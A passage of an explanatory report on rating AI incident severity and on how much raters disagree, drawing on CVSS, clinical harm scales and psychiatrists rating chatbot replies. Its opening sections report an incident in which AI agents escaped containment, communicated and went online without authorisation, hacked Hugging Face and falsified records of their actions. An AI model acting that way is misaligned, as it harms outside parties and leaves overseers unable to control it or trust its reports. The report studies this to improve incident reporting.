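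The day before a Senate hearing on AI agents, a legal group sued OpenAI, seeking a court order to keep its agents out of other people's computers. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

### Whether OpenAI had to report it

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to Mission Local.

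The law requires a death or injury for its loss-of-control category, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted, but not for its deception category. The state may have given its official answer on deception too early. METR published its findings on 26 August, more than two weeks after the hearing, and they included evidence that agents had falsified records of their actions. The state therefore answered without the most relevant evidence, though the law's exception for evaluations might have led to the same answer.

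Covino and colleagues thought the incident probably fell below the thresholds in Illinois and New York too. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened.

The EU's rules appear broader. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. A company could therefore have to report its own agents' intrusion into an American firm to the EU but not to California.

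### Rating by the worst plausible outcome

A rating based on realised harm depends partly on luck. OpenAI's containment had failed, and OpenAI later found that monitors it had not been running on those tests would have caught the activity. Hugging Face's own security team stopped the attack on its systems. Very few safeguards had worked, which would favour a high rating on a scale like INES, whatever the agents took. Gomez and colleagues' near-miss criterion, which covers narrow escapes that reveal a weakness shared by other systems, would also favour a high rating.

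Rating incidents by potential harm might have helped OpenAI earlier. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed unauthorised communication between agents and some unauthorised internet access. Nobody outside the company had been harmed, and the leaders who responded to a related security problem in July did not realise what the communication meant. When one of its most severe alerts goes off, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind it unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

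The drawback of rating failures by their worst possible outcome is that too many could be rated at the top level, as might happen on Anthropic's jailbreak scale, because people can imagine almost any failure of a capable model ending in catastrophe. Advocates of regulation would also have a reason to describe the worst case vividly, and companies would have a reason not to disclose near misses. OpenAI published far more about the intrusion than US law required, and critics took much of their evidence from what it published.

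Efforts to avoid inflating severity can also go too far. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the event was in one sense unsurprising, because AI systems have cheated on tests for years and have recently become very good at hacking. It still argues that people who describe the event as anything less than a misaligned AI going rogue are missing the point.

This kind of rating needs a limit on what counts as "plausible". Ignoring any outcome with less than a 1% chance of following from what had already gone wrong would exclude the 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths, which was the reason for considering probability. A ceiling on near misses, as in INES, limits inflated ratings without discarding rare disasters, though it underrates the worst ones.

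Publishing separate ratings for what happened and what could have happened would avoid some of this. In the dosage case, the realised physical harm is 2 on the MIT scale. The potential harm would be 3, because a tenfold overdose can kill but 240 deaths would not be plausible when only two people are known to have needed hospital treatment. For the Hugging Face intrusion, sensible raters could agree that the realised harm was low and still rate the potential harm anywhere from 2 to 5, because they have only one such event to judge from.

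## How much do raters disagree, and why?

Raters disagree about the severity of even familiar failures, such as common software flaws and medication errors. Nearly all measurements of this disagreement come from software security and healthcare. No published study seems to have tested how closely independent raters agree on the severity of AI incidents.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 incidents and each calls 10 of them severe, but they agree on only three of those:

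| | Rater B: severe | Rater B: not severe |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: severe | 3 | 7 |
| Rater A: not severe | 7 | 83 |

The two raters agree on 86 of the 100 incidents, so their percentage agreement is 86%. That figure is high mainly because there were 83 incidents that neither rater thought severe. At least one rater called the other 17 severe, but both did so for only three of them.

A statistic called kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If each rater had picked 10 incidents at random, both would have picked the same incident 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would have passed over it 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). Chance alone would therefore give 82% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining gap the raters closed:

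- Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
- In the example, (0.86 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. By convention, researchers call 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These labels don't show whether the agreement is good enough for a particular purpose, such as deciding on a recall.

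The gap between percent agreement and kappa can be even larger in practice. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, family doctors reviewed 3,447 cases and agreed 92.9% of the time on whether a prisoner had suffered avoidable harm, but their kappa was only 0.12. The doctors and the research team agreed less often, on 69% of 335 cases, but their kappa was higher, at 0.37. These figures imply that chance would have produced about 92% agreement in the first comparison and about 51% in the second.

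When severe cases are rare, a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. If the two raters in the example had each called 50 incidents severe and still agreed on 86 of the 100, kappa would have been 0.72. Kappas from studies with different cases are therefore only roughly comparable. The basic version also treats ratings of 2 and 3 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5, so some researchers use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for close ratings.

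### 196 people score the same flaws

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, tested how consistently people apply version 3.1 of CVSS. They recruited 196 people who had used it at work for an average of 6.5 years, and each person scored four flaws from a set of eight. The researchers had first asked experienced users which questions caused the most arguments, and concentrated on three: where the attacker has to be, whether a user must do something, and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component (called scope). The results therefore show how much raters can disagree on hard questions, and they may well agree more on easier ones.

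| Question | Flaw | Most common answer | Share who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Google Chrome opens a malicious PDF | Network | About 70% |
| Attack vector | Adobe Acrobat opens a malicious PDF | On the machine | About 60% |
| User interaction | The victim clicks on a malicious link | Required | 76% |
| User interaction | The victim visits a page that an attacker has tampered with | Required | 58% |
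| Scope | All five flaws tested | Unchanged | About 60% each |

The attack works only if somebody visits the tampered page, which the official guidance counts as user interaction. Many raters answered that no interaction was necessary, because people visit web pages all the time without an attacker persuading them to. On scope, one participant wrote: "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Most raters got scope wrong for the two of the five flaws where the official answer was "changed".

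These disagreements can change what a company does. The Acrobat flaw officially scores 7.8, which is High. A rater who instead answers "network" and "changed", and keeps the other answers the same, gets 9.6, which is Critical.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 43% changed severity level, and the share for individual flaws ranged from 34% to 56%. 68% of the participants changed at least one of their two ratings, which is about what we would expect if each rating independently had a 43% chance of changing.

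A person's values probably don't change much in nine months, and the researchers gave the raters no new facts about the flaws. So most of these changes must come from carelessness, or from questions vague enough that the same person can answer them either way.

Wunder and colleagues found that scoring accuracy did not depend on years of experience with CVSS or on how well people thought they knew the official documents. Attending one of FIRST's training courses had no detectable effect either, but so few participants had attended one that the study could easily have missed a benefit. People who consulted the official documents while scoring were more accurate, as were those who could correctly answer questions about them. About 30% of participants had never read the documents, and the typical assessment took five minutes.

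Together, the personal factors explained only 12% of the variation in accuracy. The researchers conclude that the problem is more with the scale than with the people who use it. This is plausible, although the other 88% could include personal differences they didn't measure. FIRST has since dropped the scope question. In version 4.0, raters score damage to the flawed system and damage to other systems separately, but the study covered only version 3.1, so it can't show whether this has helped.

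### Identical descriptions with different scores

Inconsistent scores also end up in the National Vulnerability Database, where other people rely on them. In *The Flaw Within*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues examined 124,034 of its entries and used software to group those whose descriptions meant the same thing. They found 12,866 entries, about 10% of the total, in groups where the scores did not match. Many of those scores may be right, because one odd score is enough to make a whole group inconsistent.

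The cleanest evidence of disagreement comes from flaws whose descriptions match word for word. Zhang and colleagues found 2,234 groups of these flaws, and scores differed within 528 of the groups (24%). One group contained three flaws in the same Hewlett Packard Enterprise backup product, with identical one-sentence descriptions but scores ranging from Medium to Critical.

Some of these differences are mistakes, such as text an analyst copied from another entry and forgot to change. Others may be correct, because two flaws can differ in ways that a one-sentence description leaves out. Readers of the database can't tell which is which, so they would have to find out more about a flaw before knowing how urgently to patch it.

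More detail doesn't always help raters score a flaw correctly. In *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS* (2018), 67 students scored security flaws with and without extra information. Some of it changed how often they made mistakes, sometimes for the worse. One addition described a flaw in a Cisco device as "post authentication" on the administrative interface. This could lead students to think the attacker had to be logged in as an administrator, when the attacker only needed to reach the interface from inside the network.

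### What security training adds

*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018) compared 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students who had specialised in security, and 19 security professionals. All attended the same introduction to CVSS and then had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws from short descriptions. The researchers checked the participants' scores against those of the expert group that maintains CVSS.

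People with a background in security were 30 to 60% less likely to make an error than those without one, but they still made many. On whether an attack needed special conditions, a question with only two possible answers, the untrained students were wrong 47% of the time, while the security students and professionals were each wrong 35% of the time. The professionals did clearly better than the security students only on user interaction, where they were wrong 28% of the time and both groups of students were wrong 45% of the time.

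Raters' confidence did not reliably indicate accuracy. The researchers print one randomly chosen answer sheet from each group for a flaw in Microsoft's fax software. The untrained student reported being confident in the assessment but got all seven answers wrong.

Among the professionals, each additional year of experience was associated with roughly 20% fewer errors on two of the seven questions, but only 13 of them had completed the background questionnaire. Wunder and colleagues found no such benefit in a much larger group. Experience probably matters less than one might expect, at least once people know the basics.

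### Clinicians rating harm to patients

Rating harm to patients is closer to rating an AI failure such as the dosage error, because the rater has to judge an injury. Hospitals in several countries use scales derived from two American ones. The harm scale of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) runs from no harm to death. The NCC MERP index, named after a national council on medication errors, starts with circumstances that could cause an error and ends with errors that may have contributed to a death.

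*The reliability of AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* (2015) describes two surveys in which quality and safety managers at American healthcare organisations rated nine scenarios. Each survey used a different version of the scale. In *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (2020), Lee, Yoon and colleagues asked 287 nurses in South Korea to rate nine scenarios on a seven-level scale adapted from the NCC MERP index. In *Getting the whole story*, two researchers rated the harm described in patients' complaints.

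Two other studies used pharmacists as raters. *Development and evaluation of the pharmacist intervention evaluation (PIE) system* tested a new classification of drug problems in Chinese hospitals, and *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* examined prescribing errors in children.

| Study | Raters | Kappa for severity |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, Yoon and colleagues | Nurses | 0.21 |
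| *PIE system* | Pharmacists | 0.42 |
| *AHRQ Common Format Harm Scales* | Quality and safety managers | 0.51 with the older version, 0.47 with the newer one |
| *Getting the whole story* | Two researchers | 0.63 (weighted) |
| *Electronic medication management system* | Pharmacists who had practised together | At least 0.76, and 1.0 a year later |

The Korean nurses agreed most when the harm was obvious. 71% gave surgery on the wrong part of the body the top rating, which covers errors that may have contributed to a death. They were more divided over a mislabelled specimen, which 38% rated "moderate harm" and 36% rated at the top level. A wrong label causes harm only if someone acts on it, so the nurses may have imagined different consequences. They also disagreed about a medication overdose, which 48% called mild, 32% moderate and 8% severe.

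The Chinese pharmacists' agreement (kappa) was 0.42 on severity but 0.86 on whether the problem had been resolved. The same people judged the same cases, so the difference must come from the question. Whether a problem has been resolved is mostly a matter of fact, while rating severity can require guessing what would have happened to the patient.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies that four AI models had written to invented users with mental health problems. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes learning the scales, practising on examples and discussing their differences. Each then rated every reply independently, without knowing which model had written it.

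Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the replies, was 0.19 for the severity of potential harm and 0.16 for its likelihood. Anything below 0.40 usually counts as poor. The psychiatrists' ratings were furthest apart on replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, where a wrong rating could matter most.

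The low correlation somewhat overstates the disagreement. Severity ratings were bunched near one end of the five-point scale, with one psychiatrist averaging 4.73, and when ratings are bunched, small differences have a large effect on the correlation, much as rare severe cases do on kappa. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every measure but later treats a high severity score as meaning more harm, so it is hard to tell which psychiatrist was strictest about harm.

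The interviews afterwards are more informative than the correlation. One psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another cared most whether it would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply could fail by driving the person away. The third emphasised that a reply suitable for one culture might be wrong for another.

These priorities led to very different ratings for how clearly a reply conveyed the limits of what an AI can do. The third psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. The first was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and was not presented as therapy. The third gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the first gave a 4. Each applied a consistent standard, so more practice would not necessarily have made their ratings agree.

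### Age, gender and ethnicity

Ratings can also depend on who is on the panel. The best-known evidence is DICES, a 2023 dataset in which people of different ages, genders and ethnicities judged whether conversations with a chatbot were safe. Jafari and colleagues cite it as showing that demographic factors systematically predicted much of the disagreement. Judging whether a conversation is safe is different from rating how severe a failure was.

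The make-up of a panel can affect the result, as an invented example shows. Suppose 10% of younger raters and 40% of older raters would call a certain failure severe. A panel of 80 younger and 20 older raters would produce 16 votes for "severe", while one with 50 of each would produce 25. A rule that requires at least 20 votes would lead to action with the second panel but not the first, even though no rater had changed their mind or made a mistake.

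Groups of raters may disagree because they know different facts or because they weigh harms differently. Older people, for example, may be more worried about wrong medical advice because they take more medicines and know what an overdose can do, or they may simply give more weight to that kind of harm. The raters' reasons would help to separate these causes, which can't be done from scores alone.

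### AI models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of incidents using the same instructions each time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says the tracker's model agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, but it hasn't yet published the article supporting this claim, so outsiders can't check which incidents the experts rated or how well they agreed. If the experts agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.3 for example, the model could match them equally well and still be a poor rater.

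The published evidence about the tracker is older and less formal. In the 2025 spot checks, Mylius found that the model's severity ratings differed from a human's more often in categories with verbal descriptions than in those with numbers. The two ratings were far apart for some incidents, partly because the news reports lacked detail or contradicted each other.

Several studies have compared models with people on other questions about AI incidents. In *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, a model and human raters decided which incidents matched a precise question, such as whether a self-driving vehicle had caused injury or damage. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) makes this comparison for how organisations respond to incidents, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) for whether people had relied too much on an AI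 system.

| Task | Two humans | Model and human |
|---|---|---|
| Match incidents about self-driving vehicles | Kappa 0.56 | Kappa 0.69 |
| Match incidents about chatbots and self-harm | Kappa 0.68 | Kappa 0.81 |
| Label the response to an incident | Overlap 0.66 | Overlap 0.76 and 0.81 |
| Identify overreliance on AI | Only one human rater | Kappa 0.53 |

Overlap here is the number of labels that two raters share, divided by the number that either of them used.

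The models did well on these tasks, but three or four human raters are too few to show that a model is as good as a person. The matching study describes its comparison as a sanity check. The researchers ran one model once, and they suspect that one rater, whose answers matched the model's perfectly, may have seen the model's answers. On the narrower question of whether the harmful event had occurred in self-driving incidents, the model agreed with people less (0.51) than they agreed with each other (0.80).

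A model can also agree with people more closely than they agree with each other without being more accurate. Suppose one person who tends to rate high gives an incident a 4, and another who tends to rate low gives it a 2. A model that gives it a 3 is closer to each of them than they are to each other. But if all three ratings are based on the same incomplete news article, the true severity could still be a 5.

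The raters in the matching study also labelled severity, but the paper gives no figure for how much they agreed on it. The closest measurement seems to be in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, where coders checked 150 incidents involving children. They reached acceptable agreement on the type of harm but only moderate agreement on which incidents to flag as worst cases.

The matching study includes a survey of 44 people who work on AI risk, and 28 of them gave the highest possible score to the need for better ways to estimate how severe different types of incident are.

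### Four causes of disagreement

Two people who rate the dosage failure on the MIT scale could disagree for four quite different reasons:

| Cause | Example from the dosage failure | What would resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A rater misreads 240 wrong answers as 240 injuries | A second check |
| Missing facts | Nobody knows whether any of the other 238 people died | Tracing those people |
| Vague definition | Level 3 covers "1 to 99 casualties", which could mean only deaths or could include the injured | A clearer anchor |
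| Differing values | One rater thinks it grave to expose 240 people to a possibly fatal dose, and another counts only actual harm | A decision about what the scale should measure |

Raters should try to resolve disagreements that come from the first three causes. If two raters differ because one misread a number, a good process should catch the mistake. It should also look for missing facts, though sometimes nobody can recover them. When a definition is vague, there is no right rating until somebody clarifies it, but the vagueness is still a fault in the scale, and raters have no reason to preserve the disagreement it causes.

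Raters who agree on the facts and understand the scale can still disagree about how severe a failure is because they have different values. Pressing them to agree would only hide the disagreement. If an organisation needs a single rating to decide what to do, it should choose whose standard applies and take responsibility for that choice.

It can be hard to tell whether raters disagree because a definition is vague or because their values differ. If the psychiatrists' scale had required a 2 for any reply in which the AI did not identify itself as an AI, all three would have given nearly the same scores, and the agreement statistics would have improved a great deal. But the first psychiatrist would still have thought the rule too strict, so the scale's designers would have settled the disagreement by taking one side.

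Researchers can partly separate the causes of disagreement by removing them one at a time. Asking the same people to rate a case again after several months shows how much of the disagreement is inconsistency. Researchers can then give all the raters the same facts and a clearer definition. If the raters still disagree and can explain why, the remaining disagreement probably reflects their values. In the prison study, the family doctors often recorded harm where the research team saw poor care that had not hurt anyone. The two groups may have disagreed about the facts, the meaning of "harm" or how seriously to take bad care, and each would need a different response.

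### Which remedies work

Rewording a scale to clarify vague definitions doesn't always improve agreement. When AHRQ revised its harm scale, kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.47. Managers using the older version had trouble telling "temporary harm" from an injury that only required additional treatment, while those using the newer version confused moderate harm with the levels on either side. The revision seems to have moved the confusion to a different part of the scale, since agreement improved on some scenarios and got worse on others.

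Raters may disagree less when a scale defines severity with numbers instead of adjectives. The MIT tracker's model differed from people less often in categories with numerical anchors, but nobody has tested the same kind of harm with and without numbers. Numbers also don't help when the facts are unknown. An anchor of "1 to 99 deaths" is clear, but the dosage company still doesn't know whether anyone died.

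The benefits of training depend on what people practise. Almost all the Korean nurses had received patient safety training, and 63% reported that it covered how to grade incidents, but their kappa was the lowest in the table. The pharmacists who reached 0.76 had repeatedly classified the same patient records and met to discuss their differences. They could not start collecting data until their agreement was good, so the result shows that a small, specialised team can rate severity consistently, but not how much the practice improved their agreement. The psychiatrists also practised together, though only for 90 minutes, and this did not overcome their different priorities.

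An easier step is to have raters keep the official guidance open while they work, which seems worth trying for a five-minute CVSS assessment. In the study by Wunder and colleagues, people who did this were more accurate, though they may also have been more careful to begin with.

Adding raters helps cancel out individual errors. Jafari and colleagues calculate that the reliability of severity ratings rises from 0.19 for one psychiatrist to 0.41 for the average of three. By the same formula, it would take about 13 psychiatrists to reach 0.75, the usual standard for excellent reliability. Few companies would pay for that many, and when raters disagree because their values differ, averaging more ratings produces a more stable compromise but doesn't resolve the disagreement.

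Most organisations that use two or three raters need a rule for when they disagree, and each rule affects the results:

- Discussion until the raters agree, as in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. This catches errors, but a senior or stubborn rater may prevail for the wrong reasons.
- A majority vote. For *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, three specialists rated each error, and the researchers left out of the main analysis any case on which all three differed. This can remove the hardest cases.
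- The more severe rating. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, used this rule when two clinicians disagreed about a harmful medical suggestion.

The last rule reduces the chance of missing a severe case but increases the number of false alarms. If two raters each independently rate 10% of mild cases too high, at least one of them will overrate 19% of mild cases (1 − 0.9²), and the mistaken rating will stand. If each also rates 10% of severe cases too low, both will underrate only 1% of severe cases. This is sensible for a hospital deciding which errors to investigate, but it would inflate a public count of severe incidents.

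None of these studies measured what happens when an organisation publishes the whole spread of ratings. Doing so would not make the raters agree, and some readers would find three numbers less useful than one. But it is the only one of these remedies that preserves a difference in values, and it takes almost no extra work once the ratings exist. The organisation should also publish the raters' reasons, because raters can give the same rating and still disagree. For instance, METR and Anthropic both rated the risk from misaligned models as low, but METR gave much less credit to the company's safeguards.

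Publishing every rating would also make it harder for a company to report only the one that suits it. Otherwise, if the dosage company asked three doctors to rate its failure and they answered 2, 3 and 3, it could publish only the 2 and accurately call it an independent medical opinion.
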